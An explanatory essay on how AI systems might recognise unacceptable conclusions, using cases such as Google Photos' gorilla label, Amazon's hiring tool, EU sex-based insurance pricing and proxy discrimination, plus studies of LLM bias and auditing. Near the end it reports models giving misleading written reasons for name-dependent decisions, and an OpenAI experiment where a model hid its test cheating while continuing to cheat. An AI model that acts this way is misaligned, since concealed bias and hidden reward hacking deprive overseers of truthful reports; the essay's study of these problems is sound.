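An applicant who can discuss her low rent with a loan officer can also object to the lender's use of some other fact about her, even if that fact is true and helps predict repayment. A system that replaced the officer would have to notice such problems itself or leave them for someone else to find. To notice them, it would have to recognise socially unacceptable conclusions, which are conclusions that violate a social, moral or legal norm when they are drawn, stated or acted on, whether or not they are accurate.

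### A false label, a biased score, a forbidden price and bad news

In June 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had filed pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, under "Gorillas". A perfect classifier would never have made this mistake, but it was also much worse than filing a dog under "Horses", because racists have long compared Black people to apes. A program that counts every mistake equally takes no account of this difference.

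Suppose the program assigns a 70 per cent probability to a picture showing a gorilla and 30 per cent to it showing a person. If all mistakes are equally bad, it should label the picture "gorilla". If calling a person a gorilla is 1,000 times as bad as leaving a gorilla unlabelled, it should use that label only when the probability of a gorilla is above 99.9 per cent. Somebody has to know that calling a person a gorilla is an insult to choose a number like 1,000.

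Amazon's recruiting tool had a different fault. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had been building a program since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. It learned from ten years of CVs sent to Amazon, most of them from men. It marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Its scores may have reflected Amazon's past hiring quite well, but past hiring is poor evidence of who would do the job well. Amazon made the program ignore those terms but couldn't be sure it wouldn't find others, and eventually gave up the project. The company said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

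Insurers who charged men and women different prices often had good statistics. EU law allowed the practice as an exception where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The EU's Court of Justice struck down that exception in 2011, with effect from December 2012, in a case that the Belgian consumer association Test-Achats had started. The Court did not find the insurers' figures wrong, so better figures would not have made the practice lawful. Even if an insurer is right that a woman will probably claim less, it may not use that conclusion to set her price.

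Other conclusions are true and merely unwelcome. A city might pay for a tutoring scheme and then learn from a well-run trial that the pupils gained nothing. The result would embarrass the organisers, but nobody would break a social norm by drawing this conclusion, publishing it or cancelling the scheme. A system that suppressed it would make the city more likely to keep spending money on a scheme that doesn't work.

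A system can't sort conclusions into these groups by their content alone. A road safety office can publish that young men have more crashes and aim a campaign at them, but an insurer in the EU isn't allowed to charge them more for being men. Someone also has to know where the data came from. A developer who took Amazon's past hiring decisions as a fair measure of talent could have mistaken the low scores the program gave women for an unwelcome truth.

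### Forbidden base rates

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied how people react to statistics like the insurers'. They used the term "forbidden base rates", where a base rate is how common something is in a group. Participants read about an executive setting home insurance prices for towns with different rates of fire and burglary. They generally accepted higher prices in the riskier towns when the description left out race, but many, especially liberals, objected to the same prices when it said that most people in those towns were Black.

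In another experiment, participants set prices themselves and learned about the racial pattern only afterwards. Liberals tended to want to revise their prices and became more interested in volunteering for anti-racist causes. Tetlock and colleagues called this moral cleansing, in which people try to restore their view of themselves as decent.

The information about race did not change how many houses would burn, but these participants did not necessarily let their feelings override the evidence. The executive had to decide what to charge, and people can accept an estimate and still reject a price based on it, as the Court of Justice did. The experiments don't establish whether participants had such an argument in mind or only recoiled at the mention of race. A system that learned from their answers might therefore learn only to react against mentions of race.

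### Can a belief wrong someone?

The insurer's critics object to how it uses a statistic. Some philosophers think it can be wrong even to form a belief about a particular person from one. In *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011), Tamar Gendler discusses an incident from 1995. The historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at his club in Washington when a white woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. He was Black, as were many of the club's attendants. Gendler argues that people in a racially unequal society are at an epistemic disadvantage whether they ignore base rates and lose information, or take them in and have to work to control the resulting associations.

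Rima Basu goes further, arguing that a belief can itself wrong someone, even if the evidence supports it and nobody acts on it. In one of her examples, a waiter correctly expects a Black diner to tip badly because of a statistic about Black diners. On her view the diner still has a complaint, because the waiter treated him as an object to predict rather than as a person who would decide for himself. Some philosophers with similar views hold that a believer needs more evidence than usual when the belief, if false, would morally injure someone.

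Critics such as Georgi Gardiner reply that most of these beliefs already fail ordinary standards of evidence. Suppose 19 of the 20 Black men in a club are attendants. This supports the belief that a given Black man there is probably an attendant, but not the outright belief that he is one. Franklin pointed out that all the attendants wore uniforms, so someone who noticed that he wasn't wearing one would have had no reason left to think he was an attendant. Other critics accept that a belief can be both well supported and hurtful, but think the wrong lies in how people treat one another because of it.

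Gardiner's reply works well for the coat check and less well for the waiter, who may have no other evidence about the diner. But the waiter could leave the question open until the bill comes and lose nothing by waiting. The dispute changes little for an insurer's software, since it calculates an average that the law already forbids using. It matters more for software that tells its user something about a person, for example by labelling someone on a club's camera feed "probably staff". Basu would object to the label even if nobody handed Franklin a coat check. Gardiner would want to know why the software ignored his clothes. Both objections give the developer a reason to make the software look for evidence about the individual before it relies on his race.

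### What survives when the insurer deletes sex

An insurer that wants to obey the Test-Achats ruling may delete sex from its data. Suppose it expects yearly claims of 600 from each man and 400 from each woman, and insures equal numbers of both. It still records job type, and 80 per cent of the men but 20 per cent of the women do manual work. Men who do manual work claim no more than other men, and the same is true of women. Job type is therefore purely a proxy for sex. A proxy is an input that carries information about a characteristic the system is not given or may not use.

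A model that sees only job type will find that the average manual worker costs

0.8 × 600 + 0.2 × 400 = 560,

because 80 per cent of manual workers are men. The average for everyone else is 440. If the insurer charges these amounts, the average man pays

0.8 × 560 + 0.2 × 440 = 536

and the average woman pays 464. The gap was 200 when the insurer priced by sex, and 72 of it survives.

| | Price by sex | Price by job type | One price |
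|---|---|---|---|
| Man, manual work | 600 | 560 | 500 |
| Man, other work | 600 | 440 | 500 |
| Woman, manual work | 400 | 560 | 500 |
| Woman, other work | 400 | 440 | 500 |
| Gap between average man and average woman | 200 | 72 | 0 |

A woman who does manual work now pays 560, more than the 400 she paid under open discrimination. Adding more inputs can widen the gap between men's and women's average prices. If the car, postcode and shopping habits let the model predict sex correctly for 95 per cent of both men and women, 162 of the original gap of 200 remains.

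An auditor who changed the sex on a customer's form would find no effect, because sex is not an input to the model. The auditor would also find that men and women with the same job pay the same. Discovering that job type is only a proxy for sex would require comparing manual workers with other workers of the same sex, which is possible only if someone has kept a record of customers' sex for checking.

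He would have to do this before calling the price unlawful, because some inputs linked to sex also affect the risk. After the ruling, the European Commission advised that insurers could still use such an input if it was a risk factor in its own right. It gave engine size as an example, even though men on average drive more powerful cars.

### Four tests of recognition

A system could avoid some bad conclusions by blocking a list of words, but few people would call that recognition. A more demanding standard has four tests:

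- The system detects the violation without anyone pointing it out.
- It does so for the right reason.
- It can do the same in new cases that differ from those it learned from.
- It responds properly once it has detected the violation.

A filter that blocks prices calculated from a column headed "sex" would catch the old price list but miss the one based on job type. A system that flagged every mention of manual work would catch the new list for the wrong reason. It would also wrongly flag the list if manual workers really did claim more because they drove further. The right reason to flag the new list is that job type stands in for sex and predicts nothing else. This is a normative reason against the price, even if the system flagged it for some other reason.

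### Predicting disapproval

Language models are very good at predicting what people will find inappropriate. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. Each of 555 Americans had rated 50 scenarios on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 estimated the average rating of every scenario, and its estimates were closer to the averages than the ratings of any of the 555 people. Three later models each did better than at least 96 per cent of the people.

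The comparison favoured the models, because their task was to predict the average while people gave their own opinions. Someone who sees nothing wrong with kissing in a cinema, but knows that others mind, would count as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who judge appropriateness are largely estimating a shared norm. They also suggest giving people the same task as the models, which would be a fairer test.

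The models' mistakes suggest how a model can predict people's ratings without grasping the reasons behind them. People rated reading in church 6.4 on average, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7. Strimling and colleagues think people pictured hymns and scripture, while the model treated reading as a private activity that might disturb the service. People rated mumbling at the cinema 4.0, but GPT-4.5 estimated 1.3. "Mumble" is usually an unflattering word, but anyone who knows why talking in a cinema is rude can work out that mumbling is the considerate way to do it.

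The models also tended to err in the same direction, so an employer that used one model to check another's judgement would miss some of their shared mistakes.

The American result does not hold for the rest of the world. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared four models with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. On average, the models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. They were also poor at identifying which societies disapproved more of a given behaviour, with average correlations of 0.23 to 0.33 between their estimates and the survey, where 1 would be a perfect match. They did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper.

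When Eriksson and colleagues asked questions without naming a society, three of the four models gave answers closest to those they gave for the United States. Asking in the local language helped modestly. No model recovered the measured differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or in Arabic. The models may lack the knowledge, or the questions may not have brought it out.

Disagreement within a society causes a similar problem. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that language models matched people's judgements of real moral dilemmas when most people agreed, but failed to capture the range of views when people were divided. Tetlock's liberal and conservative participants disagreed about the insurance prices, so a model that predicted only the majority's reaction would miss much of the dispute, and even one that predicted both sides' reactions perfectly wouldn't settle who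 is right.

### Testing for moral competence

In 2026 Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, proposed in *Nature* testing more than prediction. Their paper distinguishes moral performance (producing morally appropriate outputs) from moral competence (producing them because of morally relevant considerations). The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author interviewed by the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news service, UAB Reporter (2026), thinks that talk of AI's "moral expertise" presumes an ability nobody yet has tests for.

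*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises three difficulties that the proposal describes. One, the "facsimile problem", is that a model may reproduce moral reasoning from its training data. Because that data probably includes the standard dilemmas and commentary on them, Haas and colleagues want testers to write unfamiliar cases designed to make models err. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

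"Moral multidimensionality" means that many considerations bear on a case, while other details are irrelevant. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Testers should therefore vary both kinds of detail and see which ones change the answer. With the insurer, they could replace job type with shopping habits, and a competent system should still flag the problem. Changing the currency should make no difference. If they add that manual workers of both sexes claim more than other people, the system should reassess the case.

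The remaining difficulty is pluralism. Norms differ between cultures and professions, and a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints. According to UAB Reporter, a cleverer test can't remove this difficulty. Haas and colleagues suggest that developing separate tests for different cultures may take a global effort.

May doesn't believe that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. Some evidence supports his caution. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers could shift when the researchers relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", so models whose answers shifted weren't relying only on moral reasons.

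Most existing tests also don't measure whether a model can detect morally relevant features, which was the hard part of the insurance case. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, complain that testers usually present short scenarios with these features already highlighted. They propose testing five abilities: identifying the relevant features, weighing them, connecting them to reasons, reaching a coherent judgement and recognising what information is missing. The insurer's system would need the last of these, because the price list alone doesn't show whether manual workers claim more.

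Someone still has to judge whether the model identified the right features. If another language model does this, it has to be morally competent too. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) avoids this circularity by checking whether a model picks out the same moral features after changes that shouldn't matter. This helps detect unstable answers, but it can't be sufficient, because a system that never noticed proxies for sex would also be stable.

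### Told not to discriminate

A model may answer quiz questions about discrimination well and still discriminate when carrying out a task. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models to decide whether to interview job candidates. They gave a model the same CV under different male and female names, some typical of white Americans and others of Black Americans. Every prompt also contained one of four warnings against bias, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal.

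Given only the CV and the warning, the models treated the groups almost equally. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include: the company's name and location, text from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Interview rates then differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. For Mistral Small, an open model, the gap between Black and white candidates grew from 2 points to 11. The gaps all favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

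This is the opposite of what Amazon's tool did, but the employer had still told the models to ignore race and sex. The gaps stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks removed every phrase praising diversity from Meta's careers page, so those phrases do not seem to have caused them.

Asking for reasons before the decision removed the gaps in one setting, but they returned when the employer wanted only the top 10 per cent. In one condition, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 CVs when the name changed, but did not mention race or sex as a factor in its written reasoning for any of them.

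Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the influence of race and sex inside four open models. They compared the average activations for Black and white candidates, and for men and women, to find a direction u for each characteristic. For each direction they changed a list of activations v to

v − (v · u − b)u,

where v · u measures how far the activations lie along the direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If white candidates average 2 on this measure and Black candidates 6, every candidate gets a 4. Parts of the activations that have nothing to do with the direction stay as they were.

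The remaining gaps were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The change also reduced bias when a CV showed no name but mentioned a link to a historically Black college such as Morehouse, although the researchers had not used colleges to find the direction. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. An employer that uses a model through a company's website can't make this change itself because it has no access to the activations.

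The repair made the decisions fairer, but it was Karvonen and Marks, not the models, who recognised the violation and prevented it. This may be just as good for an applicant, as long as the people responsible think of every characteristic that needs the same treatment.

### Looking for biases nobody has listed

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tried to automate that search. They had a language model read a few dozen applications and suggest features that might affect decisions on them. For each feature, it then wrote two versions of many applications, one with the feature and one without. They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, and kept a feature if it changed the tested model's decisions but that model cited it in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision flipped.

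Some decisions will flip by chance, so Arcuschin and colleagues compared the flips in each direction. For example, a model might judge 2,500 loan applications, each in two versions that differ only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. If it approves 150 applications only with a minority religion and 58 only with the majority one, the difference is 92, or about 3.7 per cent of the total. Chance alone would almost never produce such a large difference. They found an effect of this size in Claude Sonnet 4, which cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the flipped cases. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one applicant and acceptable for the other.

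This comparison of directions matters because language models are unstable in general. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that some models used to rank applicants could react as strongly to changes unrelated to race or sex as to changes in either. A single flipped decision therefore doesn't prove that a model discriminates.

The effects Arcuschin and colleagues found were mostly between 2 and 6 percentage points, and again favoured women and minorities. The search also found biases that earlier researchers hadn't tested for, such as preferences for Spanish speakers in a job that didn't require Spanish and for loan applications written in a formal tone. To check the method, Arcuschin's team gave a model secret biases, and the search found 85 per cent of them.

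### Can audits do without explanations?

These results seem to support the philosopher Maya Krishnan, who doubts that AI systems need to be interpretable. According to Pedeferri's (2021) summary in *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan argues that people value interpretability as a means to other ends, such as fairness, and may reach those ends in other ways. An employer that wants to avoid discrimination, for example, can look for it directly. Like Babic and colleagues, Krishnan distinguishes causal explanations from justifications.

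Karvonen and Marks found large gaps by comparing the models' decisions, while the models' explanations would have misled anyone who relied on them. Neither this comparison nor the work of Arcuschin and colleagues required access to the models' calculations. Krishnan's argument is therefore stronger for finding kinds of discrimination that somebody has already thought of.

But a gap in outcomes doesn't show what kind of conclusion produced it. Compare the insurer whose job types predict nothing with one whose manual workers, men and women alike, cost 100 more because they drive further. If the second insurer charges them 100 more and ignores sex, the average man pays 80 extra and the average woman 20. An auditor who looked only at average prices would find a gap of 72 at the first company and 60 at the second. Yet the first is using job type as a proxy for sex, while the second is using it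 as a genuine risk factor. To tell them apart, the auditor needs to know why job type predicts claims, which he can learn from the claims data without examining how the model works.

Krishnan's argument works against the demand that people be able to follow a model's calculations, but auditors still need partial explanations, such as those from paired tests.

Auditors need to know what to test. Neither a person nor a language model would be likely to list a combination of spending dates, job changes and account balances that has no name. Examining the inside of the network might reveal it. After an audit finds a feature, somebody has to decide whether it is acceptable. Arcuschin and colleagues leave that decision to the people who use their method. A preference for formal writing may be reasonable when hiring someone to draft contracts, but in lending it may only penalise people with less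 schooling.

### Refusing, flagging and silently altering

A system that detects an unacceptable conclusion could refuse to give it, give it with a warning, or quietly replace it with a more acceptable one. The right response depends on what is wrong with the conclusion.

Google apologised to Alciné and stopped the program from using the label "gorilla" at all, which is a kind of refusal. In 2018, *Wired* found that Google Photos still didn't identify gorillas in pictures of them. This is a small loss for a photo album, and it reliably prevents the insult. But it doesn't fix the program's ability to tell people from animals, and it would be a bad solution for a camera that counts gorillas in a nature reserve.

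Refusal would also be wrong for the failed tutoring scheme, since the city needs the result. The system should report the result and how certain it is. For a tool like Amazon's, a flag would be more useful than a refusal. The program could withhold the star rating and display a warning that its data show whom the company used to hire, not who did the job well. But a flag is useful only if its reader has the time and authority to act on it. If a recruiter gets a warning with every CV, she will soon ignore the warnings.

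The insurer might be tempted by silent alteration. Suppose its system knows that men cost 600 and women 400, but reports an expected cost of 500 for everyone. The price of 500 is lawful and covers the claims while the customers are half men and half women. If the share of men rises to 70 per cent, the average cost becomes

0.7 × 600 + 0.3 × 400 = 540,

and the insurer loses 40 on each customer without knowing why. It would do better to keep the accurate estimates for planning its reserves, set one price for both sexes, and say openly that it does so. The estimates were never forbidden, only their use in setting an individual's price.

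When a system silently alters a conclusion, the change is harder to detect than a refusal, and it hides a decision about values. A system that adjusts a group's hiring scores might be correcting a bias in the data or adding one. Karvonen and Marks also altered what their models would have concluded, but they published the method, the size of the effect and the drawbacks. Others can therefore dispute whether everyone should be placed at the midpoint between two groups.

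### Training for acceptable reasons

Developers could try to make a system respond properly by rewarding it for giving acceptable reasons, but this could change the wording of its reasons without changing its decisions. If a rater marks down any hiring explanation that mentions race, a model that favours one race but writes about "relevant experience" gets the same full marks as a model that ignores race. Training on those marks would therefore not favour the fair model.

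In tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race and sex far more often than the other models. It sometimes counted an applicant's background in her favour because she would add to a university's diversity. In loan decisions it sometimes noted the applicant's background and called it irrelevant. A rater who disliked such remarks would prefer the models that left them out, including those whose decisions changed with the applicant's name. Training Grok to write like those models would deprive auditors of evidence and might not make its decisions any fairer.

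In OpenAI's experiment with programming tasks, a model learned to stop writing about its cheating but went on cheating, which suggests that this risk is real. A developer could instead reward the model for making the same decision when only the name changes, and not grade the written reasoning. This would not make the reasoning complete, but it would not push the model to hide anything. The training would also have to cover proxies, since a model that ignores names can still infer someone's race from her college.

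A lender may still want its letters to applicants to be polite and lawful. It can have a person or a separate program write them, and check each stated reason by rerunning the application with that fact changed.
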